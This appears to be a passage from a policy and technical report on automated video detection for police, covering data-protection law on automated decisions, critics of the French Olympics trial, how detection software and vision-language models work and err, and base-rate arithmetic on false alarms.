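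The Act defines the key terms better than the European directive does. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and significant if it has an adverse legal effect on the person or a similarly significant adverse effect. Clicking "accept" on every alert shouldn't count as meaningful involvement, but the Act leaves this open to dispute, and ministers can specify by regulation what does count.

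For policing, the exception to the safeguards may matter more than the safeguards. Police can withhold them where necessary, for instance to avoid prejudicing the detection of crime or to protect public security. They must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. The decision can therefore take effect before a person reviews it. A later review can lift a fine or remove a marker from a database, but if the decision sent armed officers to a bus stop, a review the next morning is too late to prevent any harm they caused.

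### Is sending a patrol a decision about a person?

Everything above depends on the answer to this question. A few cases are easy. If software detects a car in a bus lane and a penalty notice goes out without human review, that is a solely automated decision with an adverse legal effect. If software detects a fall and an ambulance comes, the fallen person is affected, but hardly for the worse. Sending police officers falls somewhere between these two cases.

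The argument that an alert is only a preliminary step is fairly strong. An alert gives a place and a type of event, and the software doesn't identify anyone. The arrival of a patrol car changes nobody's legal position. An officer looks at the scene before deciding whether to question, search or arrest someone, and needs legal grounds at that point. By this reasoning, the automated part ends before anything significant happens, and the European directive and the British Act have little bearing on unreviewed alerts.

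A ruling on credit scores makes this harder to argue. SCHUFA, a German agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts, and a bank refused a woman a loan after receiving her score. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced a number and that the bank had made the decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The court reasoned that there would otherwise be a gap in protection, because the agency would escape the rule by not having made the decision, and the bank could not explain a score it hadn't calculated.

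A police force could create the same gap. The software company would say that it only raises alerts, the dispatcher that they only passed one on, and the officer that they acted on what the dispatcher told them. The judgment interpreted the EU's general data protection law, which does not apply to police forces when they are fighting crime, but article 11 of the directive has much the same structure, and there is no obvious reason to read "decision" more narrowly there. The AI Act's legislators also seem to have seen dispatch this way. In the preamble, they explain that dispatch systems are high-risk because they "make decisions" in situations critical for people's life and health.

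The comparison with SCHUFA has limits. Its score concerned a named woman, and the refusal followed from it almost automatically, whereas an officer who reaches a station entrance can see that the three men are laughing and drive on. How strongly the officer draws on the alert depends on what it reports. An officer sent to "crowd forming, north exit" can assess the scene before acting against anyone. An alert for "man with a gun, grey jacket" singles out one person, and the officer may reasonably fear that pausing to assess him will get someone shot. The officer could therefore force him to the ground before any human has judged whether he is armed.

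A workable test is whether the officer would have had reason to do the same thing based only on what they saw on arrival. If so, sending the patrol was only a step towards the officer's own decision. If the officer acted because of the alert, there is a good case for treating it as an automated decision. Under this test, most unreviewed alerts about falls, fires, crowds and closed zones would be lawful in the EU without special legislation, while unreviewed gun alerts would need a law that authorises them with safeguards. Courts have not adopted this test, and a cautious force would want national legislation before sending either kind.

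A decision can count as solely automated even if a dispatcher took part in it. European data protection authorities concluded in guidelines of 2018 that human involvement has to be more than a token gesture, and has to come from somebody with the authority and competence to change the outcome. An operator who opens the clip and is free to dismiss it meets that standard, but a dispatcher who reads a label aloud without having seen the video does not.

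## The case against automated detection in public places

Some critics think the harm lies in the software's constant analysis of video, which human review does not change. In the hypothetical month described earlier, an operator who opens every alert can protect the people in those 200 clips, but the software also analyses the other 2,159,800 with no operator involved.

The critics disagree about the remedy. La Quadrature du Net's *Algorithmic Video Surveillance*, a brochure from May 2024, calls for a complete ban on algorithms that analyse human activity for the police. Stanley (2019), in *The Dawn of Robot Surveillance*, a report for the American Civil Liberties Union, wants lawmakers to prohibit mass surveillance of this kind and restrict other uses, but counts software that helps lifeguards at swimming pools among the beneficial uses. France's official advisory commission on human rights,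 the CNCDH, takes the most moderate position in its *Avis sur la surveillance de l'espace public* (2024). Its members unanimously asked for strict limits and a public debate, and they regard software that looks for fires as far less of a threat than software that automatically follows a person.

The two French bodies also doubt that human review works well. The CNCDH points out that the software records every alert, which may tempt an operator to send a team rather than dismiss the alert. But the main objections would apply even if operators judged every alert perfectly.

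### Constant analysis may change how people behave

Stanley argues that recording people in public has become cheap but having someone watch the recordings is still expensive, so most of what people do in front of cameras remains "practically obscure", a phrase from the US Supreme Court. Software removes that expense. If people know that a system is assessing their conduct second by second, and that anything it flags could bring a police officer, they may avoid harmless behaviour that might look odd. Someone waiting for a late friend might keep walking round the block if she thought standing still would trigger an alert.

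The CNCDH expects people to hear about "augmented" cameras, and about facial recognition abroad, without learning what the local software looks for. They may then feel more and more watched in streets where people have historically been anonymous. La Quadrature du Net argues that even software that searches for an abandoned suitcase also analyses the people around it. Nobody can opt out of the French trial, because the decree behind it excludes the usual right to object to the processing of personal data.

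The main reply is that the software identifies nobody. According to the official assessment of the trial, the Comité d'évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025), detection used no biometric data or details such as the colour of someone's clothes. The analysis servers kept the settings and, for each alert, the date, time, camera and type of event. A passer-by who triggers no alert therefore appears only in the ordinary recording.

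This deals well with the fear of a permanent file on everyone's movements, but it does less for someone who triggers an alert. The committee accepted that operators with enough cameras could then follow that person by eye from one camera to the next. Operators could already do this with ordinary cameras, but with an alert they know whom to follow.

There is little evidence on whether automated detection changes people's behaviour. The Comité d'évaluation found no sign that the trial had discouraged people from going anywhere or encouraged them to. In its online survey of 1,005 people in December 2024, 81 per cent favoured cameras with software that spots risky situations without recognising anyone, though 62 per cent thought artificial intelligence would make general surveillance commonplace. Support was only slightly lower, at 76 per cent, for software that recognises a particular person,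 so the ban on identification may matter less to the public than to lawyers and campaigners.

However, only one respondent in five claimed to know precisely what the trial involved. Committee members often found the posters too small for passers-by to notice, and only 32 people visited the national railway's web page about the trial during the Olympics. People don't change their behaviour because of software they haven't noticed, so the French results are weak evidence that constant analysis has no effect. For the same reason, La Quadrature du Net's complaint that the software makes people conform is hard to reconcile with its complaint that the software is largely invisible.

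The CNCDH's version, in which people have only a vague idea of what the cameras do, seems more plausible. Participants in the committee's discussion groups often associated the trial with facial recognition, which the law forbids. Yet most readily accepted surveillance in public because, they said, they had done nothing wrong. A better test would be to ask people with more reason to worry, such as demonstrators or people the police regularly move on.

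### Someone has to decide what is abnormal

La Quadrature du Net argues that no behaviour is suspicious in itself, and that software makers and police configure detection software to match their own idea of proper conduct. One French product, Jaguar, treated people as suspicious if they stopped often, were in a group, or moved too slowly or too fast. Other systems look for loitering, people on the ground, or gatherings at the entrances to buildings.

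Such settings most harm people who live or work in the street, including homeless people and sex workers, and young people who have nowhere private to meet, because they have fewer places where they can sit still for an hour without a camera recording them.

Companies also help set the norm. The CNCDH explains that they usually choose the images from which the software learns, while some systems learn the regular patterns of a place after installation. Those systems can flag someone sleeping on a bench because most people walk past it, even if nobody decided that sleeping there is suspicious.

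The French reply is that public authorities set the list of eight events to detect, which doesn't include loitering, begging or meeting friends in a doorway. The Défenseure des droits, the state's independent defender of rights, was worried about discrimination but accepted that a short list helps to prevent it. The Comité d'évaluation found no discriminatory use. Operators chose metro stations because they were near public events or were major interchanges, and the national railway allowed only administrators to change the settings.

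This is a good answer for the French trial, although the CNCDH objects to two of the eight events. It thinks an alert for walking against the flow reflects an overly standardised idea of public order, and it asks what threshold users will choose for "too many people". The answer also depends on which events are on the list. In *Surveillance Company Flock Now Using AI to Report Us to Police*, Stanley (2025) objects to a product in the United States that flags "suspicious" patterns of movement from number-plate records. That product doesn't analyse conduct on video, but it shows a company offering to generate suspicion itself.

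A legal list also leaves the choice of cameras and zones to the system's operators. The Comité d'évaluation gives the example of a stadium where detection covers only one stand, to target a younger or poorer crowd. It also found that the software could mistake people sitting beside their luggage in railway stations for objects, which might draw extra attention to homeless people if someone misused the system.

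Human review helps with part of this problem, because an operator who receives a fall alert and sees a man asleep can close it without sending a patrol. But if the man sleeps in the same doorway every night, he may set off an alert each time, and a stranger in a control room will look at him whenever that happens.

### A narrow trial can widen

La Quadrature du Net describes the French legislation as a "strategy of small steps". The critics' account runs as follows:

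1. Towns bought detection software before any law specifically allowed it. By one estimate that La Quadrature du Net cites, as many as 200 had software from a single company, BriefCam.
2. The 2023 Olympics law authorised a trial at large events. The Paris police first used it in April 2024, at a Black Eyed Peas concert and a football match.
3. Parliament then prolonged the trial twice, and the second time, in the RIPOST law, it added places with no connection to an event.

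Before the second extension, a group of left-wing and Green deputies tried to keep the end date of 31 December 2027. Amirshahi, Arrighi and colleagues argued in *Sous-amendement n°1012* (2026) that no evaluation had convincingly shown the software to be effective. The Assemblée nationale rejected their proposal.

The people using the software wanted more, too. The Comité d'évaluation recorded these requests:

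| Who asked | What they wanted |
|---|---|
| Paris transport operator (RATP) | Detection of fights, following people without biometrics, and permanent authorisation for some places and uses |
| One RATP employee | Finding unlicensed street sellers |
| Video operators at the national railway (SNCF) | Detection of violence and damage to property, automatic searches for people in real time, and help with later investigations |
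| Cannes police | Following number plates, and searches such as "white lorry" or "red car" |
| Paris police | Switching detection on at short notice after an incident, without a link to an event |

The request about street sellers is the most revealing, because an unlicensed seller of sunglasses poses no risk of terrorism or serious harm and is the kind of person critics expect such software to burden.

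The committee asked lawmakers whether a future law should allow detection for any purpose connected with people's safety and let each operator choose which events to detect. It did not recommend such a law, and noted that one would make the software an ordinary police technique, which could spread to intelligence work and border policing. It also called detecting fights delicate, because this would require analysing behaviour.

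Supporters can reply that requests for wider use don't have to be granted, and the trial offers some good evidence for this. The Paris police considered using detection software to find out what had damaged fibre-optic cables on three successive nights during the Olympics, but decided that the law probably didn't allow it. Officers watched the footage instead and found that the cause was a beech marten, a small relative of the weasel. RATP refused to test crowd detection with its own staff in a closed station because it was unsure whether the test was legal. Parliament also voted on each extension and kept the ban on facial recognition.

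A parliament may also legitimately try a programme on a small scale and then decide to expand it. Critics therefore need to show that calling the programme a trial has weakened the scrutiny it would otherwise have faced.

Opponents' best evidence is that the programme grew after an assessment with mixed results. The government's Olympics delegation explained, reasonably, that it wanted more time because the software had not matured and heavy policing at the Games had made it less useful. But if both good and mixed results justify an extension, it is hard to know what result would have ended the trial. Parliament could have answered this objection by setting a standard in advance.

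Technical limits are also less likely to keep the list of detectable events short. Stanley (2025), in *Machine Surveillance is Being Super-Charged by Large AI Models*, explains that older products recognise only a narrow range of objects on which their makers have laboriously trained them, and warns of a more powerful generation that draws on advances in language models. By June 2026, people could ask such systems about footage in ordinary language. Schneier (2026), in *The Realities of AI Video Surveillance*, quotes a European official who was delighted to be able to "look for behaviour, not objects". If adding street sellers to a search takes one typed sentence, the law is the main barrier to doing so.

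### The finding that the trial infringed no liberties

The official evaluators, the Comité d'évaluation, found no breach of the Constitution, EU law or the trial's own legal framework in its design or use. The committee included members of parliament, academics, a judge and a lawyer, as well as senior officials from services that used the software. Some members met representatives of La Quadrature du Net and the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, both rights groups, and the committee published the groups' objections with its report.

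The Paris prefect of police signed the order authorising automated detection for the start of the Olympics on the eve of the opening ceremony. The order was not published until five days later, when the software was already running, which made it harder to challenge in court in time. In Cannes, agents at first had no individual logins, but the town later corrected this.

The finding is strong evidence against the claim that operators abused the trial. It is less relevant to the argument about wider use, because the committee judged the programme as it stood. The committee said that such a limited trial could not settle whether artificial intelligence belongs in video surveillance generally, and that any future threat to fundamental rights would depend on political choices outside its remit. It also warned against people getting used to this kind of surveillance.

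### If the software never made a mistake

Some of the critics' complaints concern errors that perfect software would not make, such as mistaking a seated traveller for a suitcase. Another such error, which the CNCDH raises as a risk, is treating a hood as a sign of danger because hoods were common in the training images.

Even perfect software would assess everyone, so the objection to constant analysis would still apply. It might even become stronger, since people could no longer count on the system to overlook them. The objection about abnormal conduct would also still apply, because accuracy means matching a definition. A perfect loitering detector would find everyone who loiters, including every rough sleeper, and whether it is fair to look for them would remain a political question. Police and transport companies would probably push harder for new uses, because they have more reason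 to extend a tool that works.

These objections apply whether or not a person reviews the alerts, but review takes staff time, which limits how much minor misconduct police can pursue. Stanley warns of "oppressively extreme enforcement of petty rules", and La Quadrature du Net reports that operators in some French towns already review software alerts in order to fine drivers. Without that review, the number of fines would no longer depend on how many operators a town can afford. Critics who think human review is not enough therefore still have a reason to prefer it to no review.

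## How software recognises a crime or accident, and how often it errs

Detection software makes many mistakes, and the kind of mistake depends on the method. The three main methods are to write rules about tracked objects, to train software to score how abnormal a stretch of video looks, and to have a language model describe the video. A single product can combine them.

### Rules about tracked objects

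Rules suit events that somebody can define by position, direction or time. The software works in three steps:

1. It finds the people, vehicles and bags in each frame and draws a box around each of them.
2. It links the boxes from one frame to the next into tracks, which give every object a path and a speed.
3. It compares each track with the written rules and raises an alert when a track matches one.

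Software might flag a bag as abandoned if it doesn't move for two minutes while nobody stands within three metres of it. A crude rule for detecting a fall is that the box around a person changes from tall to wide and stays that way. Most of the eight events on the French list suit this method.

When such a system goes wrong, a technician can often find the step that failed. *Automatic Event Detection for Signal-based Surveillance* (Xu, Fookes and Sridharan, 2016) describes several weak points. Many systems of that time found objects by comparing each frame with the static background, which works for a fixed camera but not for one on a moving drone. Indoors, the ceiling limits how high a camera can hang, so people block each other from view, and the same person seems to change size and speed while crossing the room. If two people cross and the software swaps their tracks, a rule about who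 walked away from a bag will give the wrong result.

Better object recognition reduces these errors, but it doesn't help with events such as robbery, for which nobody can write a good rule.

### Learning from videos of crimes

In the second method, software learns from examples instead of following written rules. It can learn from ordinary footage alone and flag whatever looks unusual. In *Real-world Anomaly Detection in Surveillance Videos*, Sultani, Chen and Shah (2018) doubted that this was enough, because nobody can film every kind of normal behaviour and the same behaviour can be normal in one setting and alarming in another. They wanted the software to learn from footage of crimes as well.

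Crimes are rare and varied, so no collection of videos will include every kind, as *A Survey of Single-Scene Video Anomaly Detection* (2020) points out. Someone would normally also have to mark where each crime starts and ends, which takes a long time.

Sultani and colleagues avoided most of the marking by labelling each training video only as normal or abnormal, without recording when any event happened. Ten annotators searched the video sites YouTube and LiveLeak for surveillance footage of 13 kinds of event: abuse, arrest, arson, assault, burglary, explosions, fighting, road accidents, robbery, shooting, shoplifting, stealing and vandalism. They collected 950 such videos and 950 normal ones, 128 hours in all.

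Training then went as follows:

1. The researchers divided each video into 32 segments of equal length, which for an average video of four minutes means seven or eight seconds each.
2. An existing neural network converted each segment into 4,096 numbers that summarise its appearance and movement.
3. A small new network turned those numbers into a score between 0 and 1.
4. The training program took one abnormal and one normal video, found the highest-scoring segment in each, and adjusted the new network to push the abnormal video's top score above the normal one's.

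Let *A* be the top score in the abnormal video and *N* the top score in the normal one. The basic loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is

loss = max(0, 1 − *A* + *N*)

If *A* is 0.6 and *N* is 0.5, the loss is 0.9. If training raises *A* to 0.9 and lowers *N* to 0.1, the loss falls to 0.2.

An abnormal video must contain the event somewhere, so its top-scoring segment is the best available guess at where. A normal video contains no such event, so its top-scoring segment is the likeliest false alarm, and training pushes that score down. In one training video that the researchers followed, the network gave high scores to both normal and abnormal segments after 1,000 rounds. After 3,000 rounds, the normal segments had begun to score low.

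The full version adds two penalties, where *s*ᵢ is the score of segment *i* in the abnormal video:

loss = max(0, 1 − *A* + *N*) + λ₁ Σ (*s*ᵢ − *s*ᵢ₊₁)² + λ₂ Σ *s*ᵢ

The first penalty discourages sudden jumps in score between neighbouring segments, since video is continuous. The second discourages high scores throughout a video, since most events are short. The penalties' weights, λ₁ and λ₂, were both 0.00008.

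The dataset's 13 categories of abnormal event include arrests as well as shootings, so software that learned from it perfectly would alert police to arrests made by other officers.

### Eight years of scores on the same test

Researchers usually grade these systems by the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the chance, in per cent, that a random frame from a real event gets a higher score than a random frame from normal footage. An AUC of 50 is no better than tossing a coin, and 100 is perfect.

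Sultani and colleagues reached 75.41 on their 290 test videos. The best earlier method they tried reached 65.51, and another got 50.6. Their two penalties accounted for about one point of the improvement. Many teams have since used the same videos, which researchers know as UCF-Crime. *MuST-VAD* (2026), which presents one of the newer methods, compares the results:

| Method | Year | AUC | Average precision |
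|---|---|---|---|
| Sultani and colleagues | 2018 | 75.41 | 25.03 |
| RTFM | 2021 | 84.30 | 29.46 |
| UR-DMU | 2023 | 86.97 | 35.48 |
| MuST-VAD | 2026 | 88.63 | 42.46 |

Another method from 2026 has a slightly higher AUC of 89.44, but no figure for average precision. At these scores, the software still ranks a frame from a real event below a frame of ordinary life about one time in nine.

Average precision is closer than the AUC to what a police force needs to know. It is the share of frames above the threshold that belong to an event, averaged over many thresholds. It is much lower than the AUC because abnormal frames are scarce even in these videos. They are far scarcer on a real street than in the test set, where almost half of the videos contain one of the 13 events.

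False alarms have also become less common. Sultani and colleagues reported a false alarm rate of 1.9 per cent on normal videos at a threshold of 0.5, compared with 27.2 and 3.1 per cent for the two earlier methods. *Adaptive Multi-Granularity Temporal Modeling for Weakly Supervised Video Anomaly Detection* (2026) reports 0.54 per cent, about half the rate of UR-DMU. These figures are hard to interpret without a detection rate, because software that never raised an alert would have no false alarms.

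In 2018, the software missed a burglar climbing through an office window because the scene was dark, and raised false alarms in the same video when insects flew in front of the lens. It also raised a false alarm when people gathered in a street to watch a relay race.

The test probably leaves out many of the hardest cases, such as the ambiguous shoving that ordinary cameras often record. The annotators discarded videos in which the event wasn't clear, and people tend to upload footage in which something obvious happens.

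### What Orlando's police received

The same Justice Department grant paid for this research and for the Orlando project of 2016–18, in which Shah and colleagues built a workstation with four functions. One gave each two-second stretch of video an abnormality score and raised an alert when the score passed a chosen threshold, such as 0.5. Another looked for particular actions, such as a fight or a burglary, and drew a box around the people involved. The other two labelled faces and bodies with descriptions such as "no beard" or "long sleeve" to help investigators search footage.

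The abnormality scorer ran at 35 frames a second, roughly the output of one ordinary camera. The action detector used a network that scored 95.2 out of 100 in a test of finding and naming the action in short clips of ten sports. When Sultani and colleagues used the same type of network to name the event in their surveillance videos, it was right only 28.4 per cent of the time, compared with about 8 per cent for random guessing among 13 kinds of event. The two tests measure somewhat different things, but the gap is too wide for that to be the main reason. The surveillance videos were long and blurry, and the action was often far from the camera.

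In 2018, software was better at detecting unusual events than at identifying what they were. An operator who opens the clip can identify the event, but a patrol officer who receives an unreviewed alert has to rely on the software's label.

The Orlando project ended before the researchers could test how useful the alerts were. The city centralised control of its cameras in January 2017, which required new agreements and equipment specifications, and the police then moved to a new headquarters. The researchers demonstrated the workstation on 12 June 2018 and delivered it on 26 June, in the project's last month. By then it could display live video from nine cameras. They had planned a field evaluation but had time to collect only the "before" data, so their final report has no counts of correct, false or missed alerts in police use.

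The "before" data include a survey from the autumn of 2016, which 409 of Orlando's 744 sworn officers answered. About six in ten welcomed the technology and one in ten did not. Only 6.2 per cent expected it to be very effective at detecting injured people, while 16 per cent expected it not to be effective at all. Requests for recorded video had been falling for years. The researchers attributed this to understaffing in the monitoring room and ageing cameras that often broke down. Detection software can ease a staff shortage, but it also needs working cameras.

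### Frames, events and unfamiliar cameras

An AUC scores a program on individual frames, although police respond to whole events. Xu and colleagues give the example of a video containing two events, each two frames long. One program flags both frames of the first event and misses the second event. Another flags one frame of each event. Both programs find two of the four frames, so they have the same detection rate, but only the second program detects both events.

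The opposite problem is a score that flickers above and below the alert threshold. If it crosses the threshold ten times during one long fight, the operator may receive ten alerts, and if it flickers on an ordinary evening, the operator receives repeated false alerts. In *From Frames to Events*, Rashvand, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested three detectors that reduce each person to a skeleton of 17 joints, which protects privacy and copes better with changes in light. They turned the frame scores into events by smoothing them and discarding very short events. On one benchmark, with 137 abnormal events, the detectors had AUCs of 62 to 64. When the researchers counted events instead of frames, precision was below 10 per cent.

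That figure is bad, but the detectors would be more useful in a control room than it suggests. A reported event counted as correct only if its overlap with the real event was at least a fifth of the total time covered by the two. A two-second alert in the middle of a twenty-second fight would fail this test, although it would be enough to draw an operator's attention to the fight. The 62 to 64 was also a poor result to begin with, and the same detectors scored 81 to 87 on an easier benchmark.

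A more serious problem for a city is that its cameras differ from those that filmed the training videos. In *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability*, Rashidi (2026) built a simple detector that learns what is normal from one set of cameras and flags frames that look different. Its AUC averaged 70 on the set it had learned from, but 50 on other sets, which is no better than a coin toss. The image-recognition network that did best on its own set, with an AUC of 90 in one case, had the largest drop on the others. It had apparently learned the look of a particular place in such detail that ordinary frames from anywhere else seemed abnormal.

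Rashidi also calculated that catching 90 per cent of abnormal frames would mean about 32,000 false alarms an hour. At ten frames a second, an hour has only 36,000 frames, so a detector at this setting flags nearly everything. A real product would merge consecutive flagged frames into one alert. Rashidi deliberately chose a plain detector and used older footage in which a typical anomaly is a bicycle on a footpath. The experiment therefore doesn't measure the best current software, which usually learns from crimes as well as from normal life. But it gives a police force good reason to distrust any score from someone else's cameras. The bicycles also illustrate a general problem with anomaly scoring, since unusual things are mostly harmless.

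### Ten real events in 8.64 million judgements

Even software that scores well on a city's own cameras may not be accurate enough, because serious events are so rare. Suppose a city has 1,000 cameras and its software checks the video from each one every ten seconds. That makes 8,640 checks per camera each day, or 8.64 million in total. Suppose also that ten real events happen that day, each within a single check, and the software detects 90 per cent of them.

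If the false alarm rate is 0.1 per cent, the software raises 9 correct alerts and about 8,640 false ones. Only about one alert in a thousand is correct. In general, with *E* real events, *J* judgements, a detection rate *d* and a false alarm rate *f*,

precision = *dE* ÷ (*dE* + *f*(*J* − *E*))

The table keeps the detection rate at 90 per cent and changes only the false alarm rate.

| False alarm rate | False alerts a day | Share of alerts that are correct | Each camera raises a false alert every |
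|---|---|---|---|
| 0.54 per cent | 46,656 | 0.02 per cent | 31 minutes |
| 0.1 per cent | 8,640 | 0.1 per cent | 2 hours 47 minutes |
| 1 in 13,500 | 640 | 1.4 per cent | 37.5 hours |
| 1 in a million | 9 | 51 per cent | 116 days |
| 1 in 18 million | 0.5 | 95 per cent | nearly 6 years |

The first rate comes from the 2026 benchmark result, though the comparison is rough because the benchmark rate is per frame and the rate here is per ten-second judgement. The third is the rate in the hypothetical month with 50 cameras and 50 fights. Precision in that month was 20 per cent, partly because fights were about three times as common per camera as serious events are here. The software also judged each camera once a minute instead of every ten seconds, so it had a sixth as many chances to raise a false alarm.

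Detecting more of the events hardly improves these figures. If software caught all ten events at a false alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, more than 99.8 per cent of its alerts would still be false. The share of correct alerts depends almost entirely on how rarely the software errs on ordinary video, and research has only recently begun to concentrate on that. In 2018 Sultani and colleagues described false positive rates of 10 to 30 per cent as low. That was fair for comparing methods, but such rates are around 100,000 times too high for a city that wants half its alerts to be correct.

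There can be far fewer false alerts than this arithmetic suggests, for two reasons. False alarms come in clusters, so software that waits ten minutes after each alert before sending another from the same camera will send one alert about a flapping banner instead of sixty. A force can also reduce the number of judgements the software makes. If it covers only ten closed depots from one until five in the morning, the software makes 14,400 judgements a night, and a false alarm rate of 0.1 per cent produces about 14 false alerts, before any merging. This is a large part of why narrow uses of detection tend to work better than general ones.

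Sending every crime alert in a city straight to patrol cars would require software with a false alarm rate between one in a million and one in 18 million, depending on how many wasted journeys police would accept. The software would have to achieve this in rain, at night and during street parties. None of the benchmark results is close to that rate, and the test set has only 150 normal videos, too few to measure such a low rate even if a method had reached it.

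### Language models that describe video

The third method uses a large language model that accepts images as well as text. The software picks frames from the video, converts them into a form the model can process alongside words, and adds a question such as "Is anyone fighting?" The model writes an answer, from which the software extracts a yes or no, or a score.

With this approach, a force can type a description of a new kind of event instead of collecting hundreds of videos of it. It can also add context, for example that cleaners work in the station after midnight. *Context-structured Video Anomaly Detection with Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports an AUC of 86.08 on UCF-Crime for a method with no training on that task, which would have been close to the best specialised software three years earlier.

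However, comparisons between these methods are unreliable. An earlier method, VERA, has an AUC of 86.55 in the *MuST-VAD* comparison but 64.60 in this one, which tests the software on fewer frames. The wording of the prompt also matters, at least for smaller models. *Benchmarking Compact VLMs for Clip-Level Surveillance Anomaly Detection Under Weak Supervision* (2026) tests how much the result depends on it, using four styles of prompt on clips such as a road accident and a shoplifting. A police force that rewrites its prompt would be wise to retest the system.

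Using only some of a video's frames is itself a weakness. In the test where the new method scored 86.08, the software took one frame every two seconds from videos of less than a minute and 32 frames from anything longer, which is one every seven or eight seconds for a four-minute video. A punch takes well under a second, so the model may receive one image of two men standing and another of one man lying down. It then has to infer the punch, and could be wrong because the man might have fainted.

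Unlike the other methods, language models can also write fluent descriptions of things that aren't in the video. *An Analysis Focused on Womens Safety* (2026) gives examples from several video models. One falsely reported that a man was holding a gun, and another that he was holding a stick. A third detected nothing abnormal in a video of an abnormal event. A dispatcher who reads "a man in a grey jacket is holding a gun" may take it for a witness statement, whereas an anomaly score of 0.83 looks like a guess.

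### Asking language models whether to call the police

Recognising what is happening and deciding whether it warrants calling the police are different tasks, and the second has no agreed right answer. *As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"* (Jain, Calacci and Wilson, 2024) tested three models on both tasks, using 928 Amazon Ring doorbell videos that residents around Los Angeles, San Francisco and New York posted publicly in 2019. Each video showed one person near a home. Human annotators saw an actual or attempted theft or break-in in 39 per cent of the videos. In the rest, the person waited at the door, left, or talked to the resident.

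The researchers gave each model up to ten frames from a video and told it that the frames showed "an unfamiliar person near someone's home". They then asked either whether a crime was happening or whether the police should be called. They asked each question three times.

| | GPT-4 | Gemini 1.0 | Claude 3 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered that a crime was happening, all videos | 0.5% | 0% | 12% |
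| Recommended calling the police, all videos | 20% | about 45% | about 45% |
| Recommended calling the police, videos without a crime | 11.9% | 38.5% | 43.0% |

The figures for GPT-4 leave out its refusals, which made up about 80 per cent of its responses to the police question.

In one video, a visitor waited at a door looking at some papers. GPT-4 answered that no crime was happening but recommended calling the police because the visitor might be stealing post. Jain and colleagues call this norm inconsistency. The two answers don't always conflict, since it is sensible to call the police about someone who is trying car doors but hasn't yet opened one. But the models were also poor at distinguishing videos in which annotators had seen a crime from those in which they hadn't. From the published counts, about half of Gemini's recommendations to call the police, and nearly three fifths of Claude's,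 were for videos in which annotators had seen no crime. The proportion would be far higher on an ordinary doorstep, where thefts are much rarer than in videos that residents chose to post.

The models also disagreed with each other. GPT-4 and Gemini gave different types of answer for 30 per cent of the videos, Gemini and Claude for 65 per cent, and GPT-4 and Claude for 77 per cent. When asked again, each model disagreed with its own earlier answers only 1 to 10 per cent of the time. A city's choice of supplier could therefore change which residents the police visit, without any debate about what should justify a visit.

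The findings on neighbourhoods are harder to interpret. The researchers didn't tell the models where a video came from, but GPT-4 and Gemini were less likely to recommend calling the police in areas with more white residents, after adjusting for the activity, the time of day, the person's gender and skin tone, and other features of the area. But in the raw figures, when a crime was happening, Gemini recommended calling the police for 65 per cent of videos from majority-white areas and 52 per cent of those from other areas. When no crime was happening, all three models had similar rates in both kinds of area.

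So something visible in the videos, perhaps the houses or the street, seems to have influenced the answers, but not in a consistent direction. The wording also varied by area: GPT-4 mentioned delivery workers more in white neighbourhoods, while "casing the property" was more typical of Gemini's answers in other neighbourhoods. The researchers had expected skin tone to matter, but found no sign that the models were more likely to recommend calling the police when the person had darker skin. They suspect that developers had already worked on that bias because it was well known. A police force that tests only for the biases it has thought of could miss others.

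Jain and colleagues think it unlikely that residents would call the police as often as Gemini and Claude recommended. That seems right, but their experiment had no human comparison to test it. People sometimes disagree about these videos too. In 40 per cent of cases, the first two annotators differed on at least one question, and a third had to settle it.

### What newer models still get wrong

Those three models date from late 2023 and early 2024. Current ones are much better at interpreting images and would very probably recognise more of the break-ins. But better vision wouldn't settle how suspicious a stranger must look before police come, and a more recent test suggests that models still have trouble with this kind of judgement. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026) tested how eleven leading models sorted written emergency reports by priority, using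 fifteen pairs of scenarios in two languages. Bias was concentrated in scenarios where the correct priority was unclear, and it could reverse between the languages. Because the models worked from text, none of the bias came from misreading images.

AI models also still misread pictures. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many of the mugs in the foreground have no steam rising from them. The best five were right 96 to 98 per cent of the time on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8 per cent when a model had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of the same question. Visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of all wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with images than with text. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of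 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, also shows consistent weaknesses, for example in working out how many eggs three trays can hold.

These tests use puzzles, and Kelly and colleagues deliberately built theirs from questions that at least one model had failed. An empty pavement is easier to judge, so a 3 per cent error rate on the puzzles does not imply a 3 per cent false alarm rate on the street. The models' inconsistency is more relevant, because a fixed camera shows much the same scene thousands of times a day, with small changes in light and shadow. A model that is right about a coat on a railing at noon may be wrong about it at dusk.

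A language model is probably most promising as a second stage. A detector that needs little computing power runs on every camera, and the model checks only the clips that the detector flags. In the city with 1,000 cameras, the first stage sends the model 9 real events and 8,640 false alarms a day. If the model rejected 99 per cent of the false alarms and kept 95 per cent of the real events, about 86 false alerts and 8 or 9 correct ones would remain each day. An operator could review that many, but if the alerts went directly to patrol cars, officers would make about ten wasted journeys for every useful one.

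To make half the alerts correct, the model would have to dismiss 99.9 per cent of the false alarms. It might do so on random street scenes, but the first program has already wrongly flagged these clips, and some will show play-fights or toy guns that the model could easily mistake for real ones. Before sending officers to any alerts, a force can measure how many false alarms the model dismisses by running it on recordings of the force's own, of which a first stage like this one would produce thousands on the first day.

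## What the trials in Paris, Cannes and Mannheim found

The French trial produced counts of correct and false alerts from software that staff used on live cameras. The Orlando project ran out of time to collect such counts. The French trial's official evaluators, the Comité d'évaluation, published theirs in January 2025, with considerable detail about what went wrong. Police in Mannheim, in south-west Germany, have tried since 2018 to detect blows and kicks, which the French trial left out, but they have published far less.

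### Who tested what

The Paris police, the Paris transport operator RATP, the national railway SNCF and the town of Cannes ran the French software. From April to December 2024 they used it at 33 events, including concerts, football matches, the Olympics and Christmas markets, in about 70 places and on some 800 cameras. The three users in the Paris region had the same product, made by Wintics, and Cannes had one from a competitor, Videtics. The results are therefore mostly about the Wintics product, and they describe both products as they stood in 2024. Neither product learned from the footage it analysed once it was in use.

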